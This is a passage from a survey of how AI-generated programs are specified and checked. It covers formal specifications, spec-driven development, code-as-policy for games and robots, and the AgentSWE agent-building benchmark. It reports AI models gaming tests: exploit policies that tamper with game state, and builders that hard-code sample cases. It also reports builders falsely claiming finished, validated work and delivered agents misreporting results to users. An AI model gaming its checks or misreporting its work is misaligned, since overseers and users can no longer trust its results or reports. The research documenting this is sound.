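GPT-6 Astra's Sudoku solver and compressor had both passed verification, but before the optimisation the solver had not finished the puzzles after 15 minutes and the compressor crashed on the text. A Djinnlang specification determines what a program must output but doesn't limit the time or memory it uses, so a program can be provably correct and still be useless in practice.

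The language cannot yet describe programs whose parts run at the same time, which excludes a good deal of ordinary software. The model may also find neither a proof nor a counterexample, though this did not happen in any of the tests. If it did, the programmer couldn't tell whether the specification was contradictory, the proof was hard or the model was too weak.

### How long a complete specification has to be

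An old objection to formal specifications is that they only move the work from writing the program to writing the specification. According to *The Specification Spectrum*, a complete specification of a messy real-world application is often much longer and harder to write than the application itself.

Djinnlang offers a rare chance to compare the lengths of specifications and programs. Its three specifications total 317 lines, about as long as GPT-6 Astra's simple first versions of the programs (335 lines) and far shorter than Claude Fable 5.1's faster, optimised versions (2,433 lines). Henniger and colleagues also wrote a 4,088-line specification for the translator that processes Djinnlang code, which is itself 4,715 lines long. They deliberately repeated themselves in that specification, so a shorter one may be possible. However, puzzles, compression and interpreters have unusually exact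 definitions, and the specification for a web shop would probably be longer relative to its program.

Henniger and colleagues reply that even a long specification is useful, because its lines can be checked against one another. Their specification for printing a number obtains each digit as a remainder after division by 10. If the programmer types 100 by mistake, the line conflicts with another requiring every character to be between 0 and 9, and the proof fails. In an ordinary program, the mistake would remain until somebody noticed a wrong result. While writing the specification for the translator, they found four real mistakes because the model could not complete a proof. That project cost an estimated $1,950 and required 31,823 lines of proof, all written by the model.

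This method catches only mistakes that make a specification ambiguous or contradictory. A specification for the duplicates task that consistently keeps one copy of each number would pass every proof, even if the user wanted to delete every copy of a repeated number.

### Asking the user to check the specification

Lahiri accepts that only the user can say whether a specification is right, and concludes that systems should make this judgement as easy as possible. TiCoder, a system by Lahiri and others, shows the user individual tests instead of formulas. Like ClarifyGPT, it generates several programs and looks for inputs on which they differ, but the user always judges whether a particular output is right.

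For a request to find the elements two lists share, TiCoder might show the user a test in which [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] give [2, 2]. If the user rejects the test, TiCoder discards the programs that return repeated elements. Tests the user approves can also be used to check later versions of the program. In a small study of 15 professional developers working on benchmark problems, TiCoder raised the rate at which they correctly judged whether AI-written code was right from 40% to 84%.

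Like ClarifyGPT, TiCoder cannot reveal a misreading that all the sampled programs share. Expecto avoids this problem by producing a specification that covers all inputs, but the user then has to read logical formulas. Lee and Heo say that the specification's short, separate definitions make this easy, but their reported results measure only how well the specifications classify outputs, not how well people understand them.

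Neither approach helps users who are mistaken about what they need, as in the payment example.

### Dijkstra's objection and the defence of ambiguity

In the late 1970s, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra rejected the idea of programming in ordinary language. In *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*, he questions the assumption that people's work would get easier if machines did more of it. Changing the interface also changes the effort of communicating across it, and can increase the work on both sides.

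Dijkstra's main argument is that formal notation helps the person who uses it, because its few simple rules exclude many kinds of nonsense that are hard to avoid in ordinary language. In Dijkstra's account, mathematics stagnated while it relied on words and advanced once it had symbols, so that schoolchildren can now solve problems that once required a genius. Dijkstra thought that if computers had understood only ordinary language from the start, computer scientists would have had to spend their time working back to a formal system.

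Brooker (2025), in *On the success of 'natural language programming'*, accepts that formal notation is powerful but argues that people have always specified programs in ordinary language. Customers describe what they want, and developers ask questions such as whether "daily average" means the mean or the median. The specification comes out of this conversation, so the first request does not have to be precise. Brooker would still use formal notation where exactness matters or where a wrong result would be hard to notice.

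This reply depends on both sides taking part in the conversation. Human developers ask when something is unclear, but agents often don't, and users can correct only the mistakes they notice. Dijkstra's point about hidden nonsense therefore still applies to requests that look clear and produce a plausible program.

Don Syme, a researcher at GitHub, goes further and defends ambiguity. In *On Natural Language Programming* (2025), Syme argues that well-written ordinary language can now guide computers reliably through useful tasks. *What Kind of Programming is Natural Language Programming?* (2025) compares such instructions to constraint programming, in which the programmer states conditions and accepts any solution that meets them. On this view, apparent ambiguity is often useful generality, and part of the skill is specifying less.

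Djinnlang requires a specification to allow only a single output, even when the user would accept any of several. For a Sudoku puzzle with several solutions, the specification has to ask for the one that comes first in numerical order, which may take more work to find than an arbitrary one. Henniger and colleagues plan to relax the rule for details such as the exact wording of error messages.

Syme's defence works when the user would be happy with any of the programs that the request allows. It does not help someone who wanted every copy of a repeated number deleted, or a shop that must not charge its customers twice. Users often cannot tell in advance which open choices matter to them. A reasonable compromise would be to specify only the parts where a wrong choice is harmful or hard to notice, and leave the rest to the model.

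### Spec-driven development

Most teams that now claim to work from specifications write them in ordinary language. In spec-driven development, the team writes a structured document about the software before an agent writes the code, and treats the document as the source of truth. Böckeler (2025), in *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development*, describes three tools for it:

- **Kiro**, from Amazon, guides the developer through three documents. The first lists requirements, with criteria of the form "given this situation, when this happens, then the program does that". The second contains a technical design, and the third a list of tasks for the agent.
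- **Spec Kit**, from GitHub, starts with a "constitution", a set of rules that apply to every change. For each feature, the agent then drafts a specification, a plan and a task list, which the developer reviews.
- **Tessl** explores a more radical approach in which people edit only the specification. The tool generates the code and marks it as not for editing.

These documents leave the agent less to guess, although advocates go further and say that they stop it from guessing. *Spec-Driven Development* (Piskala, 2026) contrasts the request "Add photo sharing to my app" with a short specification that sets the file formats, the maximum size, the storage and who may delete a photo. The specification omits who may see a photo, so the agent still has to guess, and faulty access control was the most common flaw in the AI-written web applications that Deng and colleagues audited.

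Piskala's guide also cites error reductions of up to 50%, and a financial company that cut its service integration time by 75%. The company used OpenAPI files, which describe in a machine-readable format how programs call one another. Software can check those files, so the result is weak evidence about documents written in prose.

There is little independent evidence for spec-driven development. In *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found specification files in 73,030 public code repositories, almost all of them first added in 2025 or later. The practice is popular, but most of the claims for it come from people who sell or promote the tools. The researchers found only a few earlier studies, most of them small, such as one of four projects and one of a course with 14 students.

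Agarwal and colleagues interviewed 21 practitioners, eight of whom had built such tools, and analysed discussions on Reddit. Practitioners reported that agents behaved more reliably but that planning and reviewing took more effort. They used the method selectively, mainly for new features. These are perceptions, since the repository data did not measure effort or the reasons for people's choices. Some of the benefit may come from having to think the task through before delegating it, which would not require a special tool.

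Counts of repaired defects are also hard to interpret. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) describes a project in which an agent refined a specification 14 times, then wrote the program and checked it against the specification in 17 rounds. The process fixed 201 defects before a person ran the program, but that number alone does not show whether a plain prompt followed by equally thorough checking would have done worse.

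The documents can also create more work than they save. When Böckeler asked Kiro to fix a small bug, it produced four user stories with 16 acceptance criteria. Spec Kit created so many repetitive files that Böckeler would rather have reviewed the code. Thoughtworks (2026), the consultancy where Böckeler works, reports similar experiences with Spec Kit in its Technology Radar, a regular review of software tools and methods. One team discovered problems earlier, but teams also complained of wordy documents and ever-growing instructions for the agent.

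A longer document does not guarantee that the agent will follow it. In Böckeler's trial of Spec Kit, the agent wrote notes about existing parts of the program, later mistook the notes for new requirements and built the same parts again. A practitioner quoted in *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (2026) said that their team writes "must" instead of "should", because an agent may treat "should" as optional. Lahiri objects that nothing in such a document can be checked mechanically. A team can turn its acceptance criteria into tests, but these have the weaknesses described above.

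Specifications also go out of date. Agarwal and colleagues found that technical details may help the agent at first but make the document go out of date faster. Their interviewees mostly described comparing the specification with the code when they finished a change, not later. An outdated specification could mislead an agent in the same way as the stale instruction files that Xu and Wu tested.

*Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (2026) argues that teams should review the specification instead of the code, and treat the code as something they can regenerate at any time. That is reasonable if the specification determines what the program does. Djinnlang requires a proof of this, but a specification in ordinary language doesn't guarantee it. When Böckeler had Tessl generate code from the same specification several times, the results differed, and the specification needed more and more detail to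 make them more repeatable.

Böckeler compares this with model-driven development, an earlier method of generating code from formal models. It never caught on for business software because the models were too restrictive and took too much work. But their fixed structure allowed tools to check whether a model was valid and complete. Böckeler worries that generating code from prose could be just as inflexible, and unpredictable as well because it relies on language models.

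## Decision programs written for games and robots

Specifications written in prose still leave some details for an agent to guess, but the source code of a game or simulator defines the rules and the score exactly. Researchers have also used games and simulators to study the simplest form of agent logic, a program called a policy that takes what an agent observes and returns its next action. A language model writes the policy in advance, and the policy then runs without the model.

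### Commands for robots

Liang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Code as Policies*, had Codex write short policies for robots. The prompt names the functions the robot offers, such as detecting an object or moving the gripper, and gives a few example commands with matching code. A new command goes in as a comment, and the model continues with code as it would in any Python file. Here is the policy for moving right until the robot sees an apple, without the speeds that are set to zero:

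```
while not detect_object("apple"):
    robot.set_velocity(y=0.1)
```

The command gives no speed, so the model has to supply one. When the next command was for the same thing but faster, to the left and with a banana, Codex doubled the speed and reversed the direction. The command also doesn't specify what to do if there is no apple, and without one this program would keep the robot moving indefinitely. The two lines don't include a step to stop the robot once it sees the apple, so stopping depends on how `set_velocity` works.

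In simulated tests with coloured blocks and bowls, the policies completed 80% of multi-step tasks and 62% of tasks requiring precise positions, even though the prompts contained neither these instructions nor these objects. A neural network trained on 30,000 demonstrations completed almost none of these tasks. The network did better on familiar positioning tasks, completing 97% of them compared with 89% for the policies.

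Functions that people had written for the robot provided much of the skill. One of them picks up an object and places it on another, so the model only has to name the two objects.

### How much the supplied functions contribute

*CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve language models, including Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, with progressively less help. The seven simulated tasks included stacking cubes, wiping up a spill and passing an object between two arms. At the easiest level, the model could use high-level functions and received the exact position of every object. The next level replaced the exact positions with estimates from camera images. The third provided only low-level functions, such as one that computes the joint angles for a given hand position, with examples of their use. The hardest level removed the examples.

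Average success fell with each reduction in help. At the hardest level, no model matched the programs written by seven of the paper's authors, which succeeded in 88.5% of trials. The comparison favours the people because they could debug their programs until they worked, while the models had a single attempt.

The models improved when they could run their code, read the output and try again. With this feedback and low-level functions, Gemini 3 Pro did better than it had in a single attempt with high-level ones. Adding raw camera images made the results worse, but a written description of what had changed in the scene helped. Fu and colleagues used these findings to build an agent that matched or beat the human programs on four of the seven tasks. They also trained a small open model on the simulator's success signal. The model's programs then stacked cubes with a real robot arm in 76% of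 25 trials, compared with 12% before training.

Policies written as code also seem easier to control than neural networks that turn images and instructions directly into movements. Fu and colleagues changed the instructions in a set of familiar scenes, for example from putting the moka pot on the stove to putting the frying pan there. Their agent succeeded in only 14–18% of these trials, but the best of three neural networks succeeded in at most 1%. Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*. Networks can apparently learn to act on the scene and largely ignore the instructions. A network trained on the original version of this benchmark with the instructions hidden still succeeded in 92.3% of trials, compared with 96.2% for a network that could see them.

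Gao and colleagues also criticise the programs for not checking the output of the perception functions, which lets errors accumulate over a long task. The researchers are developing a competing system with explicit checks, so they stand to benefit from this argument. However, the survey *Beyond NL2Code* (2026) likewise identifies the mismatch between symbolic code and the continuous, unpredictable physical world as the central bottleneck.

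### Policies from an environment's source code

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by working only with games and simulators. They gave the coding agent Codex, running on GPT-6 Astra, the source code of each environment and had it write a policy. At every step t, the policy receives an observation and chooses an action, and the environment returns a reward rₜ. The aim is to find the policy π with the highest expected total reward over an episode (one play of the game) of T steps:

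J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γᵀ⁻¹rₜ₋₁], where the last reward is the one at step T − 1.

E is the average over chance events, and γ, which is at most 1, can give later rewards less weight. If the reward is 1 for winning a game and 0 otherwise, and γ is 1, then J is the probability of winning. The source code defines how each action changes the environment and what reward follows. Together, the source code and the objective determine which of any two policies is better, so they form a complete specification.

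The usual approach is reinforcement learning, in which a neural network improves by trial and error, often over millions of steps. In this experiment, the coding agent read the source code, wrote a policy as a program, ran it, studied the scores and recorded play, and revised it. The agent had up to 1,600 episodes per task and kept the version with the best average score over 100 of those episodes. It was not allowed to train neural networks, and the finished policy received the same observations as the networks it competed with.

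The 16 tasks came from four benchmarks:

- **The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge** consists of small battles. Each unit runs its own copy of the policy and sees only its surroundings.
- **Multi-Agent Particle Environments** require several agents to coordinate their movements or communicate.
- **MiniGrid** has grid mazes with keys, doors and moving obstacles, of which the agent sees a 7 × 7 section.
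- **Box2D** simulates physical tasks, such as landing a spacecraft or walking on two legs.

The table shows six of the tasks. The scores are win or success rates, except for the last two tasks, where they are total reward. The reinforcement-learning scores are for methods that do not learn a model of the environment. The last two columns give the average number of steps needed to reach a set target, using the faster of two reinforcement-learning methods.

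| Task | Program's score | Reinforcement learning's score | Steps, program | Steps, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, 3 Stalkers against 5 Zealots | 100% | 69.8% | 19,409 | 1,617,569 |
| StarCraft, 8 Marines against 9 | 85.3% | 94.8% | 27,413 (2 of 3 runs) | 320,452 |
| StarCraft, 6 units against 24 | 99.3% | 0% | 47,744 | 2,002,383 (1 of 3 runs) |
| MiniGrid, find a key and open a door | 100% | 0% | 1,789 | 400,000 |
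| Landing a spacecraft, no wind | 289.6 | 228.4 | 20,316 | 1,100,000 |
| Walking on two legs | 295.6 | 208.8 | 529,773 | 633,333 |

The programs beat this type of reinforcement learning on 15 of the 16 tasks. Methods that also learn a model of the environment were stronger, and one of them, DreamerV3, beat the programs on both walking tasks.

The programs' scores are slightly inflated because they come from the same 100 episodes used to choose which version to keep. Some of the baselines were also weak. The method that scored 0% on MiniGrid sees only the current view, while a program can remember where it saw the key. In StarCraft, reinforcement learning stopped after about two million steps and might have improved with more. The step counts also leave out what GPT-6 Astra had already learned in training, which probably included a lot about these well-known benchmarks. Still, the differences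 in experience are mostly so large that these objections hardly change the result. Using the model cost about $1 to $26 per task on average.

### One of the generated policies

In one StarCraft battle, three Stalkers and five Zealots face three Stalkers and six Zealots. Stalkers shoot from a distance and Zealots fight at close range. The generated policies won all their validation games, while policies trained with reinforcement learning won 6% of theirs.

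In the policy that Zhang and colleagues print, a Stalker retreats if an enemy Zealot comes within 2.8 units of distance. For the first few steps after a shot, the limit rises to 5.7, so that the Stalker moves away while its weapon reloads. Let dᵢ be the arrow from the Stalker to enemy i, and |dᵢ| its length. The basic direction of retreat is

v = −Σ dᵢ / |dᵢ|².

An enemy one unit away pushes the Stalker back with strength 1, and an enemy four units away with strength 1/4. When it does not need to retreat, the Stalker shoots at an enemy within range.

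A Zealot gives each enemy Stalker it can see a score and goes for the lowest:

score = 2 × distance + 0.2 × health + 0.1 × shield.

Distance is expressed as a fraction of the sight range of nine units, and health and shield as fractions of their maximum. Being one unit closer therefore counts for slightly more than the whole difference between full health and none. The Zealots don't communicate, but neighbours usually get similar scores and so attack the same enemy. In one recorded game, all five attacked a single Stalker from step 16 to step 25, then switched together to another.

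### What the source code contributes

Zhang and colleagues repeated the 16 tasks without the source code, giving the agent only a description of each task and its interface. Access to the code raised the average score on eight tasks, lowered it on three and left it unchanged on five. Most differences were small. An agent that can test its policies can evidently discover many of the rules by experiment, and GPT-6 Astra may have learned others during training.

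The source code mattered much more when the agent could not experiment. In one offline task, the agent had to write a policy from recordings of a robot arm in a simulated kitchen, without running anything. The arm had to complete four jobs, including opening a microwave and moving a kettle. Policies written with access to the source code completed all four jobs in 92% of episodes, compared with 3% for those written without it. The recordings show when the robot earned a reward, but not for which job. The source code contains the test for each job, so the agent could work out which movements belonged to which job.

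On six BabyAI tasks, in which an agent follows written instructions in a grid world, policies generated from the source code alone, without recordings or trial runs, succeeded in every test episode. The best of six learning methods succeeded in 65% after training on 2,000 demonstrations per task.

These results are much better than those for ordinary software requests, where agents often miss unstated requirements. Here the rules and the goal are fully specified, and any mistake that matters lowers the score. For example, one early policy for the two-legged walker let the body get ahead of the supporting foot, and the robot fell. The agent found this in the recorded play and lowered a speed threshold in two rules, after which the walker stayed upright until the time limit.

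The agent does not need frequent rewards either. When the StarCraft environment rewarded only the outcome of a battle, reinforcement learning won no games on any of the four maps. The programs won every game on three of them and 56% on the fourth.

### Where the programs fail

The programs did worse on tasks that require precise, continuous movement, especially when the agent had no access to its score. On nine offline datasets of simulated walking, running and hopping, they averaged 59.9 points, compared with 80.6 for the best reinforcement-learning method. On tasks with a robot hand, they averaged 17.4, compared with 34.8 for imitating the recordings.

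For one of the walking policies, the goal was as exact as in the other tasks, but the agent couldn't test its candidates and had to choose between them using a measure it could compute. It picked the candidate that best predicted the recorded actions in situations that had turned out well. By that measure, the chosen policy improved on a simpler baseline. When the researchers ran it, however, it scored 3.7 points, and the walker finished behind its starting point in at least 67 of 100 episodes. Matching good actions in recorded situations didn't ensure that the walker would reach such situations itself.

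The policies also depend on details of the environment they were written for. The program for eight Marines against nine could not run with other numbers of units because the length of its input changed. Zhang and colleagues let the agent revise the program once for each new battle, using the source code but no trial runs. The revised versions won 94% of games with 10 Marines against 11, 14% with 5 against 6, and none with 27 against 30. When the units could see only five units of distance instead of nine, the original program's win rate fell from 85% to 4%, and the revision lowered it to 2%. In MiniGrid, a single revision restored nearly perfect success after every change of view or layout. Reading the rules seems to be enough for a maze, but the result of a battle depends on interactions among many units, which are hard to predict without trial runs.

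### What an exact score leaves out

A score may omit something people care about, even if the program can optimise it perfectly. Gallego (2026) studied this in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, using two games where ten copies of one program share resources. In Gathering, agents collect apples and can fire a beam that removes rivals for 25 steps. In Cleanup, apples grow back only while a nearby river is clean enough. An agent gains one point for each apple and loses one each time it uses a beam to clean the river, so each agent scores higher by leaving the cleaning to others.

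A language model, either Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, received a description of the game and wrote a policy. Software checked the code for forbidden operations and ran it briefly to catch errors. Ten copies of the policy then played games of 1,000 steps, and the model used the results to write an improved version. It did this three times. The instruction was always to maximise the reward per agent.

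With sparse feedback, the model saw its previous program and the average reward per agent. Dense feedback added four social measures and their definitions. Let Rᵢ be the total reward of agent i, N the number of agents and H the number of steps. Two of the measures are

efficiency = Σ Rᵢ / H

equality = 1 − Σ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2N × Σ Rᵢ),

where the first sum in the equality formula covers all ordered pairs of agents. Equality is 1 if all agents earn the same and 0.1 if one of ten earns everything, and it can be negative when some agents end with a loss. The other two are sustainability, which measures how late in the game agents are still earning rewards, and peace, which measures how few agents the beam has removed. Efficiency is only the average reward multiplied by N/H, so any new information comes from the other three.

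| Game and model | Efficiency, sparse | Efficiency, dense | Equality, sparse | Equality, dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.47 | 3.53 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Gathering, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.58 | 4.59 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Cleanup, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.14 | 1.37 | −0.47 | 0.09 |
| Cleanup, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.79 | 2.75 | 0.13 | 0.54 |

Dense feedback made little difference to efficiency in Gathering but raised it in Cleanup by 20% for Claude and 54% for Gemini. Gallego's explanation is that having too few cleaners or too many can produce the same average reward, although the two problems need opposite corrections. Low sustainability points to too few cleaners, while low equality points to too many, because the cleaners earn less than the agents collecting apples.

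The generated programs fit this explanation. In one Cleanup policy written with sparse feedback, only four of the ten agents ever clean, and each does so only when pollution passes a fixed level. A policy written with dense feedback assigns more cleaners as pollution rises. The first policy always places the burden of cleaning on the same four agents, and an average across all ten would not show this.

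The evidence is limited because each setting had only three runs and the ranges overlap. For Gemini in Cleanup, efficiency ranged from 1.16 to 2.57 with sparse feedback and from 1.44 to 3.49 with dense feedback. The definitions alone may also have helped, by prompting the model to consider fairness and lasting resources. Even with dense feedback, the rewards in Cleanup remained quite unequal, so a designer who wants equality should make it part of the objective rather than rely on a higher average to produce it.

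### Cheating the environment

Gallego found no sign that the models exploited flaws in the games during these experiments. But when asked to look for exploits, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote five. Each policy receives the running game as an object it can inspect, and the safety check could not distinguish code that reads the game's data from code that changes it. One exploit moved its agent directly onto apples, and another disabled all the rivals.

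The most effective single exploit created new apples at every step. In Cleanup, it raised one agent's reward from 17 to 999 when the other nine ran a simple apple-collecting program. Efficiency rose to 5.99, far above the best result without cheating, and sustainability was also the highest recorded for the game. Someone who compared policies only by these measures would have picked the cheating one, much as a program can pass a test suite by tampering with the tests.

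Giving policies a read-only copy of the game would prevent these exploits. The StarCraft policies in Zhang and colleagues' experiment could not use them, because each policy ran in a separate process and received only its own observations.

### Policies that respond to other policies

When policies are programs, whoever writes one can first read another and respond to it. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* with OpenAI's o4-mini. The model read one player's program, wrote a program for the other player, and revised it using the results and any error messages. It did this for each of the two players in turn.

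In one game, two players each earn 11 points if both choose the first option, but each loses 30 if one chooses the first option and the other chooses the second. The programs immediately settled on the best outcome. They did much worse in a game of gathering food on a grid, where results varied widely and declined in later rounds. The approach comes from work on program equilibrium, a theory of how programs that can read each other's code might cooperate despite conflicting interests. Both players wanted the same outcome in these experiments, so the results do not show whether the programs would cooperate when their interests conflict.

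### Whether readable policies are easier to oversee

Liang et al. and Zhang et al. both present readability as an advantage of policies written as code. The examples give this claim some support. Zhang et al. could trace the Stalkers' retreats to particular lines, and Gallego could find the unequal division of labour in a short table of pollution levels. Discovering how little the instruction mattered to the robot networks took a separate training experiment, whereas a reader of a program could check whether the code uses the instruction at all.

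The printed code also contains some fragile assumptions. For example, the StarCraft policy identifies the map by the length of its input. If the input has 136 numbers, the policy applies the rules for the battle described above, including fixed opening moves. It would apply the same rules to any other map with an input of that length, even if they didn't suit it.

However, a reader can see a rule without understanding it. For example, the code doesn't explain why one rule in the Marines' policy applies only to unit number 5, at the fourth step, when another unit is directly behind it. The excerpt of the Stalker and Zealot policy in the paper's main text is easier to follow because it has comments explaining what the numbers mean. Most of those comments are missing from the complete program.

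Some of the policies are hardly readable. One program for a hopping robot chooses its actions by comparing the current situation with 48,000 recorded examples. The code that makes the comparison may be short, but the robot's behaviour depends mostly on the data, much as a neural network's behaviour depends on its parameters. Even when the rules are clear, a reader may not be able to predict what will happen when they run. The agent that wrote the walking policy chose every rule in it but did not foresee that the walker would go backwards.

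The evidence for readability in these studies comes from researchers explaining programs whose behaviour they already knew. Overseeing a policy is harder, because the reader has to notice a problem before it occurs. Even on small benchmark problems, the professional developers in the TiCoder study judged AI-written code correctly less than half the time without the tool's help. A fairer test would ask people to predict what an unfamiliar policy will do in a new situation, or to find a flaw planted in it.

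## Whole agents built from a written requirement

A game's source code defines an exact score, but someone who wants an agent for their own work can usually provide only a written requirement and a few examples. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested whether coding agents can build the agent that such a requirement describes. They call the coding agent the builder, to distinguish it from the agent it builds.

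The benchmark has 25 tasks. In ten creation tasks, the builder starts from an empty folder. In ten editing tasks, it adds capabilities to an existing product, such as the coding agent OpenHands. In five optimization tasks, it tries to raise a working agent's score on an established benchmark.

### How the benchmark judges an agent

Unlike the policies for games and robots, these agents call a language model while they run. The evaluators choose one model for all agents in a family of tasks. The builder writes only the harness, and so can affect the score only through its prompts, tool calls, memory and checks.

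Each requirement has four parts. The goal describes what the agent is for. The interface contract specifies how the agent starts and which files it must produce. The constraints limit what the builder may edit, install or call. The resources include data, existing code and access to the model.

Wang and colleagues define the fidelity of a delivered agent as

F = V × E[μ(x, y)].

V is a validity gate, equal to 1 if the agent starts, produces readable output and respects the constraints, and 0 otherwise. x is a case the requirement covers, y is what the agent does with it, and μ is a grade between 0 and 1 for how well the result satisfies the requirement. E is the average over cases and repeated runs, since the model may act differently each time. The benchmark estimates this average from a few held-out cases and applies the gate to each run separately. One agent for proving theorems scored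 100 out of 100 on the cases its builder could see, but succeeded on one of six held-out cases, for a score of 16.7.

### One task from requirement to grade

One creation task requires an agent that translates scientific papers and produces a web page showing the original and the translation side by side. The contract specifies the command that starts the agent and the output files, including the translated PDF and a file that links each original paragraph to its translation. The agent has 600 seconds per case, and the web page must work offline.

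The builder also receives two sample cases. One is a four-page English paper with a slightly crooked scan as its third page and a landscape fourth page. The agent has to place a Chinese translation below each English paragraph, follow a glossary, and leave equations and units unchanged. The paragraph links must lead to the Chinese text, not to the repeated English.

The builder can submit its agent up to ten times within eight hours. After each submission, the evaluators run the agent on the sample cases and return scores and comments. When the builder has finished, the evaluators freeze the agent and run it on six held-out cases. In one of these, the agent must translate a two-column paper into Japanese, and one of the paper's paragraphs continues from page 2 to page 3. The builder has not seen this case, but the requirement covers it because the agent must recover the reading order of every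 page.

A case scores zero if the agent crashes, runs out of time or produces no readable PDF. Otherwise, GPT-5.6 Sol grades the result, awarding up to 35 points for a complete and correct translation, 35 for preserving formulas and data, 12 for page structure, 8 for the paragraph links, 8 for the web page and 2 for the remaining delivery requirements. Serious faults cap the total. For example, an agent that leaves a quarter of the text untranslated can't score more than 35. The agents from the five builders in the main experiment averaged between 0 and 26.0 on this task.

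### Results

The main experiment ran five models in the Codex harness and built each agent once. Optimization scores measure how much of the remaining gap to a perfect score the builder closed:

γ = (J₁ − J₀) / (100 − J₀),

where J₀ is the original agent's score and J₁ the new one's. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, GPT-5.6 Sol raised the score from 4 to 35, which closes 31/96 or about 32% of the gap. The table shows the average for each family of tasks.

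| Builder's model | Creation (0–100) | Editing (0–100) | Optimization (gap closed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.7 | 23.9 | 4.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 5.8 | 31.6 | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19.1 | 31.6 | −4.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 15.1 | 14.0 | −7.1% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 2.3 | 0.0 | 0.9% |

Of the 50 creation runs, 20 scored zero and only three scored above 50, all of which built agents for proving theorems or repairing software. In editing, many of the scores were zero because the builder delivered nothing. Qwen3.6 never submitted any work, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash delivered on only four of the ten tasks.

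The optimization averages are mostly noise. Thirteen of the 25 runs improved on the original agent and nine made it worse, but only five of these changes were statistically significant, with three gains on BrowseComp and two losses on other benchmarks. On PinchBench, a set of office and research tasks, repeated evaluations of the same original agent had a standard deviation of 20.8 points, larger than any change a builder achieved there.

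### Overfitting to the sample cases

Eleven creation runs ended development with a score of at least 90 on the sample cases. Their agents averaged 9.9 on the held-out ones.

The clearest example is Qwen3.6's agent for analysing databases, a 2,073-line script that never calls the language model. The script searches each request for phrases from the two sample cases, such as "decline by market", and runs database queries written for that case. Its score on the samples rose from 38 to 99 and ended at 96. The six held-out requests concerned other analyses of other databases. On five, the script stopped after a hundredth of a second because the request matched neither sample case, and on the sixth it looked for a table that did not exist.

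In their last comments, the evaluators had pointed out part of the hard-coding, but the builder delivered the script anyway. Builders often failed to act on such feedback. In eight of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's ten editing runs, the evaluators pointed out a requirement that the finished agent still violated on the held-out cases.

In optimization, the chosen agents gained an average of 13.1 points on the visible cases but only 1.8 on the held-out ones, although both sets came from the same source. Part of this difference comes from choosing the best of several versions on as few as ten cases, which favours lucky scores. But Wang and colleagues also found code tailored to the visible cases in 14 of the 25 runs. On PinchBench, DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote separate instructions for the kinds of task it had seen and used keywords to choose between them. This raised the average on the visible cases from 72.8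 to 76.5, even though scores fell from 97 to 0 for summarising a meeting and from 99 to 5 for a spreadsheet task. On the held-out tasks, the new agent averaged 40.6 and the original averaged 55.8.

### Hollow runtimes

Wang and colleagues use the term "hollow runtime" for code that looks complete but does no useful work when it runs. Of the 270 creation runs on held-out cases that left an execution trace, 157 (58%) failed a validity gate, nearly all because the agent exited with an error or ran out of time. Nearly half of these failures were crashes within one second, mostly in Qwen3.6's agents. In most of the others, the agent's own check rejected its output, so the agent scored zero but told the user that it had failed.

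Reading the code did not reveal which agents would work. GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed the source code of every created agent without running it and scored each out of 100. Agents that later scored zero averaged 44.2 in this review, and those that later scored above zero averaged 45.8. These averages exclude Qwen3.6's agents, which scored lowest on both measures.

Silent failures were common in editing, where 28 of the 33 delivered agents had at least one new capability that was missing, never used or only partly carried out. One builder's extension of OpenWiki, an agent that writes documentation for software projects, passed every validity gate but left four of the five required output types empty in every held-out case. In another task, the product rejected all 53 calls that an agent made through a newly added function, but the run still counted as valid.

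Sometimes only part of the behaviour is missing. GPT-5.6 Sol extended OpenHands so that it could pause, resume and cancel work safely. Under the requirement, messages that arrive after a cancellation must not change anything. In one test, the work stayed cancelled when 80 late messages arrived, but the agent accepted every message and recorded 80 further changes. A check of the final status alone would have missed this.

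### False claims of completion

Builders also misreported their work, as coding agents did in ordinary sessions. Wang and colleagues compared the builders' final reports with the recorded actions, files and feedback. The records contradicted nine of the 40 creation and optimization reports that claimed completion, but none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure.

GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program for repairing software produced the required files for both sample cases, but it had never run the version it delivered. One round after its web research agent scored 5 out of 100 on both sample cases, Qwen3.6 called the agent complete and validated. The researchers counted a report as misleading only if the builder's own records contradicted it, not if the program merely failed on held-out cases. The true number of misleading reports may therefore be higher.

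The delivered agents can also make false claims to their users. In 13 of the 33 editing deliveries, the agent reported a result that did not match its own logs or stored data. One OpenHands agent said it had applied a set of changes exactly once when it had not applied them locally at all.

### Changing what the builder receives

Wang and colleagues varied the number of sample cases and the instructions on two creation tasks, translating PDFs and turning documents into slides. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash built each agent three times under each condition. The table shows average scores, which are comparable only within each of its two parts because the parts use different numbers of held-out cases.

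| What the builder received | Held-out cases | PDF translation | Slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sample cases | 4 | 0.0 | 4.2 |
| Two sample cases | 4 | 34.3 | 33.5 |
| Four sample cases | 4 | 33.2 | 15.2 |
| Two sample cases, no added advice | 6 | 39.2 | 29.6 |
| Two sample cases and a prescribed design | 6 | 40.4 | 7.4 |
| Two sample cases and an instruction to test | 6 | 48.9 | 31.2 |

Providing two sample cases instead of none helped a great deal, probably in part because the builder gets feedback only on sample cases. Adding two more brought no further gain on either task. Sample cases evidently help get an agent to run at all, even though builders also overfit to them.

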